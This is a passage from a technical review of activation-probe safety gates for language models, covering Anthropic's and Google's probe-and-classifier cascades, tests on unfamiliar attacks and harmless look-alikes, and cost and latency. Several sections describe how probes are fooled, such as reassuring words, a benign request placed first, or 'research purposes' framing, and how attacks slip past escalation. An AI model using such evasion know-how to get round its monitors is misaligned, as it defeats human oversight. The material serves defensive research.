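If the exchange is harmful, the low scores before the harm appeared were correct, and the new weights hardly penalise them. If it is harmless, the one confident score was a false alarm that would have cut off the answer, and the penalty is about four times as large as with equal weights. Either change alone made the probe better at catching attacks, and using both worked best.

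The researchers then compared the probe with two external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get weapons information. They set every threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe caught more attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the larger one, which Anthropic had built from Claude Haiku 4.5. These results may slightly overstate how well all three performed, because an attack counted as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after some of the harmful answer had appeared.

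The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, though the paper gives no rate. A threshold that flags few general conversations can still often flag harmless questions from chemists and biologists, because their questions make up only a small part of WildChat.

### Why the final score uses both classifiers

In the final system, the classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchanges that the probe escalates, and the system combines the two raw scores:

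final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

In Google's cascade for Gemini, a high enough probe score can flag a prompt by itself, whereas every decision to block in Anthropic's system depends partly on the second classifier. The example below assumes that the system escalates exchanges with a probe score above −1 and blocks those with a final score above 1.

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Final score | Result |
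|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 3 | 0 | 1.65 | Blocked |
| Attack B | 0 | 3 | 1.35 | Blocked |
| Harmless chemistry question | 2 | −3 | −0.25 | Allowed |
| Attack C | −2 | 6 | none | Allowed |

With a threshold of 1, the probe alone would miss attack B and block the chemistry question, and the classifier alone would miss attack A. Combining their scores gives the right result for all three. Attack C gets through because the classifier never runs on it, although its combined score would have been 1.6, which is above the threshold.

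Combining scores helps only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. When the researchers ranked the test attacks by each classifier's score, the probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller external classifier's ranking did. Adding the probe to the Haiku classifier also caught many more attacks than adding the smaller external classifier did, and it used less compute.

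The likely reason is that the classifiers use different information. The external classifiers are language models that process the text themselves, while the probe relies on the guarded model's internal representation of the exchange. A disguise that gets past Haiku may therefore not work on the larger model, and vice versa. The probe and the external classifiers share much of their training data, which is probably one reason their errors are only partly independent. The paper doesn't identify what the probe detects that the external classifier misses.

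Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, goes further and claims that Claude's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. The evidence for this is thin. Testers attacked the complete system, so their results don't show how well the probe would resist an attack aimed at it alone, the concern that Cunningham and colleagues raised in 2025.

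### A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic

Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, recording the system's decisions without applying them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%, so the second classifier cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it.

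The paper compares four systems. The cost column takes the system with separate classifiers as 100.

| System | Cost of screening | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
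| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. An updated second-stage classifier had already reduced computation by a factor of about three, so the probe and the cascade together account for a factor of roughly 14. The fairest measure of the probe itself is probably the comparison with the cascade of two language models, which needs eight times as much computation as the final system.

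Anthropic's summary presents the 0.05% flag rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for their system in 2025. In the newer paper's own table, Anthropic's later implementation of the same design flags only 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. The two systems in between flagged less than the final one. The final system, which uses the probe, flags about 39% more than its immediate predecessor, a cascade of two language models, though that increase may be reasonable for such a large saving.

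Even these comparisons are rough, because the systems guarded different models at different times. According to an appendix, the flag rates also come from each system's first week in production, while the main text attributes the 0.05% to the month-long shadow deployment. The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries that the system would refuse, although the summary calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. It could include real attacks, and it doesn't measure how many of the flags were correct.

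The final system also has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, with one found in 198,000 queries and an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. One discovery is too few to establish that it is safer than the others. At the old system's rate, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in that many queries, but one or none about 12% of the time. The rates are also harder to compare because Anthropic had by then replaced four of the eight test questions and changed the rewards. No tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Testers found none for the cascade of two language models either, but experts outside the bounty programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

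### Changes during 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the same design for cyber misuse. A probe screens all traffic, a language model then assesses the conversation, and the two verdicts together determine whether it is blocked. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks in which Claude acts as an agent, and added attacks generated by automated testers. For chemical and biological weapons, the card lists real-time classifiers among the protections but doesn't say whether they still use a probe.

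When a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system now passes the request to Opus 5 instead of refusing it. Opus 5 is less capable, so it could give less help to someone developing a weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the system rerouted almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier on new data, which cut rerouting by about 85% in its tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

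The December figures therefore can't be carried over to newer models. The share of traffic that a gate flags depends heavily on what its operator decides to block, and Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its rules. For Opus 5, it allowed users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which it had blocked on Fable 5, but continued to block the same work on compiled programs. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that its newest cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, but it attributes part of the improvement to a similar change in what it permits, so only the rest can come from a better classifier.

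A gate also has to run on all the traffic it is meant to protect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, a software setting switched off the blocking classifiers for 133 million exchanges on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors rated and tested Claude. The same setting stopped the system from logging flagged conversations, so nobody noticed. Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts, and staff who read the most suspicious ones found no clear misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* had already reported finding, during development, that bugs in the surrounding software could work as well as a jailbreak.

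## How safety gates fare on unfamiliar attacks and harmless look-alikes

Outsiders can't test the probes that Google and Anthropic run on Gemini and Claude, so researchers have tested similar probes on open models, using prompts unlike the ones the probes were trained on. These tests check whether the probes miss unfamiliar attacks and whether they block harmless requests that resemble attacks.

### From invented conversations to real ones

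The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* look for conversations in which the model's answer could lead to serious harm. This covers more than misuse, since a patient asking for medical advice also counts. For training data, the researchers had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one not, and write a message to go with each. They ended up with about 8,000 examples. GPT-4o relied heavily on telltale words, so they removed examples in which such words gave the answer away. A classifier that only counts words could still label 88.9% of the training data correctly. (One of the words that predicted low stakes was "whiskers".)

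The researchers trained the probes on activations from Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on six existing datasets, including chatbot conversations, medical reports and social media posts about mental health. The probes' AUROC was above 0.99 on new synthetic examples and averaged about 0.916 on the six datasets, where they still did far better than a classifier based on word statistics.

The probes did much worse at a strict threshold than that modest drop suggests. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model monitor caught 55%. In 10,000 conversations of which 100 are high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 and raise 99 false alarms. Real traffic would probably be harder, because the researchers removed every conversation that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous.

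Adding just 32 labelled examples from the target dataset improved the probe, and with more it outperformed Llama 3.3 70B prompted to act as a monitor. However, the researchers didn't give the language model monitors the same examples, so this comparison favours the probe. Even with 256 real examples, a probe trained on both real and synthetic data did better than one trained on the real examples alone.

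They also wrote about 100 prompts by hand to mislead the probe. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when they deleted the word "emergency". Reassuring words made the probe less likely to flag a prompt. It missed prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering", and it could underrate a serious injury if the user called it a "minor wound". In a prompt about a signal jammer, the word "jammer" scored high, but the probe gave more attention weight to "research" and "purposes", so the prompt passed. Putting a request for a Barcelona itinerary before a request for instructions on harassing people also lowered the score.

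### Same topic, different request

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests whether a gate can tell harmful requests from legitimate work on the same subject. It uses matched pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic and in similar wording. For example, one might ask for help deploying a piece of malware and the other for help analysing it during an authorised investigation. Because both requests share a topic, the topic can't explain why a gate scores one higher than the other. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them all. The main set has 70 pairs, and three further sets have 380.

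Schwarz built a simple probe for each of five models. Like the correctness direction for trivia questions, each probe is the difference between two averages, one over 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset and the other over 100 everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. Schwarz set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 AdvBench requests, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the pairs. Schwarz also ran these gates on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a dataset designed to expose overcautious models. The "broad test" in the table compares new AdvBench requests with these XSTest prompts.

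| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, pairs | Pairs in the right order (of 70) | Harmful requests caught (of 70) | Harmless requests blocked (of 70) | XSTest prompts blocked (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 | 1 |
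| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 | 0 |

The gates caught nearly every harmful request in the pairs but also blocked most of the harmless ones, even though the harmful request scored higher in most pairs. This can happen because a gate uses one threshold for all topics, and a request's topic affects its score more than whether it is harmful. Suppose the harmful request in a malware pair scores 9 and the harmless one 7, while those in a fraud pair score 6 and 4. Any threshold low enough to block the harmful fraud request also blocks the harmless malware request.

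A better threshold therefore only partly solves the problem. When Schwarz chose the threshold using some of the pairs and tested it on the rest, the average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and harmless ones blocked) was still 23% to 33%. More flexible classifiers trained on the same 200 requests made the opposite mistake, blocking at most 21% of the harmless requests in the pairs but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

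An operator who tested these gates only on XSTest would expect them to block at most about 1% of harmless requests. XSTest prompts tend to use alarming words about innocent subjects, whereas the harmless requests in the matched pairs are about something dangerous. In all five models, the middle 80% of scores for the harmless requests in the pairs lay entirely above the middle 80% for XSTest. The threshold happened to fall above nearly all the XSTest scores and below most of the scores for the harmless requests in the pairs. A low false positive rate on one set of harmless prompts therefore applies only to prompts with similar scores.

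Schwarz got much better results from a larger reference collection of 3,008 training requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. On three of the models, two methods that also account for how activations vary within each class caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests in the main set. They still blocked 9 to 18 of the 70 harmless ones, although they had blocked only one of 479 harmless requests in the data used to set their thresholds. On the other three sets of pairs, they blocked 5% to 14% of harmless requests but caught only 56% to 91% of harmful ones. If a security company sent 1,000 prompts, ten of them attacks, a gate with the main set's rates would catch about nine attacks and block roughly 130 to 250 legitimate requests.

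The blocking of 69 requests out of 70 is best read as a warning about careless training, because the first probes learned from only 200 requests, none of them harmless look-alikes. Google included harmless security questions when it trained its Gemini probes, and its preferred design flagged 6.7% of such questions in testing. Schwarz had also set criteria in advance for saying that a gate had hit the "wall" of the title. Only three of the five models met them all, and the results for the other two, both Qwen models, were mixed.

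When a language model later checked the pairs, it agreed with 94% of the labels but rated the two requests as similarly worded in only 72% of pairs. The requests in some pairs may therefore differ in more than what they ask for.

### Adding an instruction after the prompt

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, try to make harmful prompts easier for a probe to detect. After the user's message, they add a 29-token instruction that tells the model to start its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The model never writes that response. Instead, the probe reads the activation at the instruction's last token.

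The 29 new tokens can reuse the results that prefill has already cached, so the system doesn't need to process the whole prompt again. The system then deletes the new tokens' entries from the cache. Because attention runs in one direction, the instruction can't change anything stored for the earlier tokens, and the model answers as if the instruction had never been there. For a 1,000-token prompt, the new tokens add about 3% to the number of tokens to process.

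To test the probes on unfamiliar attacks, David and Fomin used 13 datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts such as jailbreaks. They trained on 12 datasets, tested on the one left out, and repeated this until each had been left out once. With an ordinary random split, a probe can learn a dataset's style and score higher on the test because of it. David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin in which classifiers of malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC when tested on a dataset that was not in their training data.

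The table shows the average share of malicious prompts that a probe caught at a false positive rate of 1%. The neutral instruction to the model is to read the message carefully, and the "A or B" instruction is to classify the input, with no explanation of what A and B mean.

| Model | No instruction | Neutral instruction | "A or B" | "Malicious or benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 50.5% |
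| Gemma 4 12B | 17.8% | 36.3% (eight datasets) | 35.3% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30.2% | 34.8% | 34.4% | 34.7% |

The full instruction raised the detection rate by 19.6 points for Llama, 24.2 for Gemma and 4.5 for Qwen. AUROC rose much less, by 3.8, 3.2 and 0.6 points, because it covers all thresholds and a limit of 1% uses only a small part of that range.

Only the Llama result clearly depends on naming the two classes. The neutral instruction alone produced most of the gain on Gemma (17.3 points) and did as well as the full instruction on Qwen. Operators should therefore test several instructions on the model they plan to use. Averages can also obscure large losses on individual datasets. On Mosscap, a set of prompts that includes attempts to make a model leak information, the full instruction raised Llama's detection rate from 4.9% to 31.6% but cut Qwen's from 14.9% to 0.5%.

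These figures may also be better than an operator would get in practice. To measure detection at a false positive rate of exactly 1%, a researcher has to set the threshold using the harmless test prompts, while an operator has to set it beforehand. The harmless prompts came largely from ordinary chat, not from legitimate work on dangerous subjects, so David and Fomin's results don't show whether the instruction would stop a gate from blocking the harmless half of a matched pair. The instruction may help with unfamiliar attacks, but even with it, the probes let through about half or more of the malicious prompts.

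### Topic or intent

Gates may mostly detect the topic of a request, since words like "emergency" can mislead them and Schwarz's gates blocked nearly everything on a dangerous subject. Classifiers that use only word and character frequencies had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on Schwarz's broad test, so a high score there doesn't require understanding what the user wants.

Negative results presented at the ICML conference in 2026 point the same way. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the unsafe beginning of an answer and read the activations at the end of it. Probes could identify the prompt's subject area almost perfectly from these activations, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model would do next had an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 points higher than always guessing the more common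 outcome. Probes trained on one subject area did not help on another in five of six combinations.

That experiment was about the model's behaviour rather than the user's intent, so it is only indirect evidence about safety gates. But it shows that a probe can appear to predict behaviour when it has mainly learned to recognise the situation. In another test, Fomin and colleagues found a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from the original. When used as a monitor, it flagged none of the 342 cases in which the model continued an unsafe answer.

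The other interpretation is that activations contain information about intent that most gates haven't learned to use. Even Schwarz's simplest probes ordered 83% to 93% of the pairs correctly, which a probe that detected only the topic could not do. The word-frequency classifiers fell to an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57 on the pairs, well below the probes, so the activations provided information beyond vocabulary. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, they reached 0.98 or more on held-out pairs and 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets of pairs. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness separately from their decision to refuse.

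The success of training on pairs is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. A word-frequency classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, so the wording of the two requests in each pair must differ systematically. In a further analysis, adding activations to text-based classifiers did not measurably improve them. The probes may therefore have learned how language models usually word a legitimate request, which someone with bad intentions could imitate.

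Both interpretations are probably partly right. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and if those are attacks and everyday requests, topic alone is enough to tell them apart. If the harmless examples include legitimate work on the same subjects, the probe has to learn a finer distinction. An operator who serves chemists or security researchers should therefore include their requests in the training data and the data used to set the threshold.

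### Responses other than refusal

A false alarm does less harm if the gate does something milder than refuse. In a cascade, it only adds some computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* suggests that a first stage could reasonably flag 20% to 40% of low-stakes conversations, which would be intolerable if every flag led to a refusal. Another option is to pass the question to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with some biology questions, so that the user still gets an answer.

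SafeSwitch, a system that Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, describe, steers the model towards a refusal that explains itself. It uses two small neural networks as probes. One estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and the other estimates the probability that the model will comply. The system multiplies them:

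p(unsafe answer) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

If a request is 90% likely to be harmful but the model is only 30% likely to comply, the product is 0.27 and the system does nothing, because the model will probably refuse anyway. If the model is 80% likely to comply, the product is 0.72, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system intervenes. A single probe trained to predict unsafe answers directly did worse than the two combined.

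The intervention changes only the model's last step, which scores the possible next tokens. Han and colleagues trained an extra set of weights for this step on refusals written by GPT-4, each with an explanation. The system adds these weights only when the probes predict an unsafe answer. Because the earlier layers stay the same, the model can reuse the activations it has already computed.

In the main experiments, SafeSwitch made its decision after the model had written three tokens, so it wasn't purely a pre-generation gate. Using the prompt alone, probes on the last few layers of Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 above 85%. Waiting for three tokens raised F1 to over 90%, because the first words of an answer help show whether the model is complying.

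The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The third row applies the extra weights to every request.

| System | Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | Harmless look-alikes answered | Win rate on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1% | 73.5% | 32.6% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 49.4% | 63.5% | 29.9% |
| Refusal weights always on | 2.3% | 36.5% | 17.2% |
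| SafeSwitch | 6.6% | 62.5% | 30.6% |

SafeSwitch prevented most of the harmful answers and avoided most of the damage that the refusal weights do when they are always on. But the share of harmless look-alikes that the model answered fell by 11 points, and the other three models lost between 9 and 23.5 points. Han and colleagues also trained the refusal weights on requests from SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM, the two benchmarks they used to measure safety, so the safety results partly reflect familiar kinds of requests. When they trained the weights on TrustLLM alone, Llama answered 29.6% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests, compared with 6.6% when they used both.

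The refusals did become more informative. For Llama, the share of refusals that gave reasons and constructive suggestions rose from 33% to 70%, according to GPT-4's ratings. For Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B, it was already about 95%, so there was little room to improve. When the gate wrongly refuses a legitimate request, an explanation may help the user reword it, but the original request still goes unanswered.

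A system could also use information outside the prompt to serve professionals who work on dangerous subjects. Schwarz suggests checking authenticated evidence of the user's role and authorisation, and not letting a high probe score alone override it. A penetration tester with a verified contract could then get help that the system would refuse an anonymous user. Schwarz did not build or test such a system.

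## What the probes add in latency and save in money

A linear probe needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each number it reads. Reading every layer therefore takes 2 × layers × width operations per token, where width is the length of one activation vector. In its Gemma 3 example, *Constitutional Classifiers++* assumes 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which gives 377,000 operations per token for the probe. The separate classifier needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is roughly 21,000 times as many. Even if the model actually had twice the layers and twice the width, the probe would need 1.5 million operations per token, still about 5,000 times fewer than the classifier.

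A probe that reads one layer at the last position needs 8,192 operations at that width, once per prompt. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes, which read every token, cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier.

A system built around a probe can still be expensive, because its other parts cost far more than the probe's arithmetic. The activations come from prefill, which the operator has to run anyway if the same model goes on to answer. A router needs an extra prefill if it reads the prompt with a model that will not answer. A cascade runs a second classifier on the requests it escalates. Serving software doesn't normally expose activations, so extracting them takes engineering time and can slow down every request.

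### The cost of a cascade

If a probe checks every request and passes a share e of them to a second classifier, the average cost per request is

cost = c_probe + e × c_second

The probe costs almost nothing. Anthropic measured a 5.5% escalation rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, and at that rate screening costs about 0.055 × c_second, or one eighteenth of the cost of running the second classifier on all traffic.

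The equation fits Anthropic's own figures. It puts the cost of the earlier cascade of two language models at 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, times c_second, compared with 0.055 times c_second for the cascade with the probe. The probe should therefore cut the cost by a factor of 7.8, and the paper reports a factor of about 8.

With a nearly free first stage, the cost depends almost entirely on the escalation rate. Halving that rate would halve the cost of the probe cascade, but would have cut the cost of the earlier cascade by only 12%. Offline cost estimates are therefore risky, because the escalation rate can be different in production. On a set of weapons-related exchanges, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a hundredfold saving over running the second classifier on everything, which corresponds to escalating about 1% of exchanges. In production, the rate was more than five times as high.

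The rate should also count tokens rather than requests. If the escalated exchanges are twice as long as average, 5.5% of requests contain 11% of the tokens, and the second stage costs one ninth of the full amount instead of one eighteenth. This is plausible for a probe that scores every token, since a long exchange gives it more chances to cross the threshold. It may be why the saving over a single classifier comes to a factor of about 14, not 18, after allowing for the newer second-stage model. (The threefold gain that the paper credits to that model is a rounded figure, so the gap could also be smaller than it looks.)

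### When a router's extra prefill pays for itself

Suppose an operator would otherwise send every query to a strong model at a cost of b. A router spends r on reading each prompt and sends a share f of the queries to a cheaper model, which costs a. The average cost per query is then

r + f·a + (1 − f)·b

This is less than b if f·(b − a) > r, so the router breaks even at f = r / (b − a).

Milios and Pal estimate that their scout costs 1.5 cents per 1,000 LiveCodeBench problems on a GPU that rents for $2 an hour. For the same problems, deepseek-v4-flash costs 90 cents and gpt-oss-20b at low effort costs 13 cents, a difference of 77 cents. The router therefore recovers the scout's cost once it sends about 2% (1.5/77) of the problems to the cheaper model.

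Wrong answers matter much more than the scout's cost here. The cheaper model solves 52% of these problems and deepseek-v4-flash solves 89%. Moving 1,000 randomly chosen problems to the cheaper model would save 77 cents and lose about 375 right answers, which would make sense only if a right answer were worth less than a fifth of a cent. The router has to find problems on which switching to the cheaper model loses fewer right answers.

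Long prompts raise r without necessarily raising the gap between a and b. Average prompt length in Milios and Pal's datasets ranged from 127 to 1,216 tokens. The scout used up 2% to 10% of the router's saving on four datasets, but about 30% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard and APPS, which have long prompts. Those figures assume that the operator runs the scout on its own hardware. At $0.12 per million tokens, the listed price of a larger model from the same family, the scout would use up 6% to 51% of the saving on most datasets, and on APPS it would cost more than the router saved. At that price, reading 1,000 documents of 10,000 tokens each would cost $1.20. That is more than the 77-cent gap in the example, so even a router that sent every query to the cheaper model would lose money unless the candidates' charges for reading the documents widened the gap.

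The extra cost is smaller if the probe runs on one of the models that might answer. If that model does answer, it can continue from its own prefill, so the operator pays for a wasted prefill only when another model answers. Varshney and colleagues state that caching can cancel a router's overhead in production. Caching can work if the encoder also answers or has already processed the same text. It can't help when a Qwen model encodes the prompt and GPT-5.4 answers, because GPT-5.4 has to process the prompt from the beginning.

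### Waiting for the first word

The first delay users notice is the time to first token, which includes queueing, prefill and any check that must finish before the answer appears. A probe on the answering model produces its score almost as soon as prefill ends, so it adds very little delay. A separate encoder adds the full time of its own prefill, because the router can't choose a model until the encoder has finished.

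In Milios and Pal's tests, this step took the scout a median of 19 to 28 milliseconds per prompt on one H100, a data-centre GPU, handling one request at a time. On a busy server, requests might also have to queue for the scout. Varshney and colleagues tested encoders with up to 122 billion parameters, which would probably take longer.

*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) reports some of the shortest times. It describes a design for a cybersecurity model with about 4 billion parameters that can answer multiple-choice questions during prefill, without writing anything. The model flags jailbreak requests in 8 milliseconds. It takes 47 milliseconds to detect whether a model has refused a request, and is right 96.5% of the time. When it writes out its verdict instead, it takes 254 milliseconds and is right 76.5% of the time.

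This fast stage closely resembles an activation probe. A small network with 1.3 million parameters reads the model's final activations at special marker tokens, much as a probe reads the end of a prompt. But Mayoral-Vilches also trained the language model for security work and merged in an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for making these decisions. An operator who adds a probe to a similar model without these changes could expect similar speed, but not necessarily similar accuracy.

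The time a probe needs also varies, so the 8 milliseconds isn't a general figure. The fast stage took 12 milliseconds on findings from security tests, 111 on source code and 456 on malware reports. The network that reads the activations is the same in each case, so most of the difference presumably comes from processing longer inputs.

The cascade equation works for average delay as well as cost. When the model classified source code as vulnerable or safe, the fast stage took 111 milliseconds and a written verdict took 616. A cascade that added a written verdict only in uncertain cases averaged 335 milliseconds, which implies that it escalated (335 − 111)/616, or about 36%, of all cases. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 90.2%, compared with 84.1% for the fast stage alone and 88.8% for the written verdict alone. On refusals, however, the cascade took about twice as long as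 the fast stage, and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 82.3%. Escalating is worthwhile only if the written verdict is more accurate than the fast stage on the escalated cases.

The average added delay can be small even when some users wait much longer. If a gate escalates 5.5% of requests to a second classifier that takes 250 milliseconds, the average added delay is 14 milliseconds and the median is practically zero, but about one user in 18 waits the full 250 milliseconds.

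The operator can have the model wait for the second classifier's decision, which delays the whole answer by 250 milliseconds, or let it start writing at once. If it starts at once and writes 50 tokens per second, it has about 12 tokens ready when the decision arrives. The system can withhold those tokens until the decision, so that the first word is still late but the answer finishes on time. It can also show them immediately, which removes the delay but lets a user see the beginning of an answer that the gate then blocks.

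Running the gate and the model at the same time wastes very little computation if the gate rarely blocks anything. At Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05%, blocking 500 of a million requests would waste about 6,000 tokens in total. A router can similarly send the prompt to the model it uses most while the encoder is still processing it. This hides the encoder's delay if the router then chooses that model, but otherwise the prefill is wasted.

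### Getting activations out of serving software

Many studies run the model twice to avoid having to extract activations while it generates answers. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) generated its answers with vLLM, a serving program that at the time gave access only to the last layer's hidden states. To get the other layers, the researchers ran each prompt and answer again in Hugging Face's Transformers library. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also ran its prompts and answers again, and found small but significant differences in token probabilities between the two programs.

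In a live system, replaying the prompt would double the prefill computation. Differences between the training and serving software could also affect a probe with a strict threshold, because the activations it receives in service may not quite match those it was trained on. It would be safer to collect the training activations and set the threshold with the software that will serve the model.

Collecting the activations for a probe no longer requires a second run of the model. *STONIC* (2026) captures the activations of every layer at the end of the prompt in the same vLLM run that generates the answer. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that saves selected internal states as the model runs.

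Extracting activations without slowing the server down is harder, as *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains. Serving programs gain speed by recording a fixed sequence of GPU operations and replaying it. An ordinary hook, which is code that runs partway through the model, interrupts that sequence. Copies of activations also take up GPU memory that the server needs for its cache of earlier tokens, so it can handle fewer requests at once. If the copies leave the GPU more slowly than the model produces them, the model eventually has to wait.

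Yu and colleagues' tool copies the activations into a separate buffer and exports them in the background. It added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time of offline batches and an average of 6% to latency under moderate online load. By comparison, the all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B adds less than a thousandth of 1% to the model's arithmetic. If a 6% delay meant 6% less capacity, a system that used the probe to skip 5% of its answers would lose money.

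An operator can avoid most of the traffic from exporting activations, however, by computing the probe's score on the GPU and exporting only the result. At two bytes per number, all the activations that the probe reads for a 1,000-token prompt take up about 377 megabytes, compared with 8 kilobytes for one layer at the last token and a few bytes for a score.

*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) takes this approach with 1,000 classifiers at once. The server kept 97% to 98% of its normal throughput and 99.8% of its cache capacity. Each classifier is a short logical rule, such as "feature A or B is present, but not C", built on features that a separate network extracts from the activations. A rule uses 3.8 features on average, and the system computes only the features the rules use, layer by layer as the model runs. A linear probe takes thousands of numbers as input, so a thousand probes would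 probably slow the server more, but most operators need only a few.

Serving software also handles prompts in ways that can break a simple probe. It processes tokens from many requests in one batch, so the probe's code must track which activations belong to which request. Two other techniques mainly affect pooled probes. If many requests begin with the same instructions, the software can store the results for that prefix and skip those tokens in later requests, so a pooled probe gets no new activations for them. The software can also split a long prompt into chunks and process them one after another.

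A last-position probe can run on the final chunk without using the stored prefix, because the model still has to process the last token. A pooled probe needs a running result from the earlier tokens. This is the highest score so far for a maximum, the sum of the scores and the number of tokens for an average, and the numerator and denominator of the formula for each head in attention pooling. A probe with a ten-token window also needs the values from the previous nine tokens. The operator can store these numbers with the prefix and reuse them, since later tokens don't change the activations of earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues give a method for updating attention probes this way, without recomputing the weights for the whole text at each new token.

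### The savings side by side

The table compares each system's reported saving with its saving against a tougher alternative. It leaves out probes used to decline questions, because the main tests of those probes measured errors rather than cost.

| System | Reported saving | Against a tougher alternative | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashok and May: skipping written reasoning | 65%, against always reasoning | No comparison with answering immediately | Passes through the model |
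| Sarfati and colleagues: immediate forecasts | 30–47%, against always reasoning | Never reasoning costs even less and loses 1.9 points on the test questions | Generated tokens |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues: routing MATH problems | 69%, against high effort | Costs 7% more than medium effort and is 0.7 points more accurate | Token prices |
| Varshney and colleagues: frontier pool | 74%, against the most expensive model | 51% against the most accurate single model, 10% against a text-based router | Token prices |
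| Milios and Pal: routing with predicted length | 9–33% on eight of nine datasets, against median pricing | 15–40% against deepseek-v4-flash on six datasets, with five points less accuracy | Billed tokens; they timed only the scout |
| Kramár and colleagues: Gemini cascade | About 98% of screening, against Flash on every prompt | No cascade without a probe | Estimated inference cost |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*: Claude cascade | About 98% of screening, against one exchange classifier | 87% against a cascade of two language models | Computation |
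| Mayoral-Vilches: detecting refusals | 81% of the time, against a written verdict | The written verdict is also less accurate | Measured time |

Only the last row shows a saving in measured time. Varshney and colleagues recorded how long each candidate took to answer but calculated their savings from token prices. A router could save money and still make users wait longer, for example by choosing a cheap model that writes long answers on slow hardware.

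The percentages are also shares of different totals. The two cascades save 98% of the cost of screening, which is only part of the cost of running the model. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's original classifiers added 23% to the computation. If the later version of that design added the same share, the single exchange classifier would add about 35% and the final system about 0.8%. Replacing the single classifier with the final system would then cut total computation by about a quarter, from 135% to 101% of what the model uses alone. This saving is smaller than the 51% that Varshney and colleagues' router achieves against the most accurate single model, but it is still large for a change that doesn't affect the answers.

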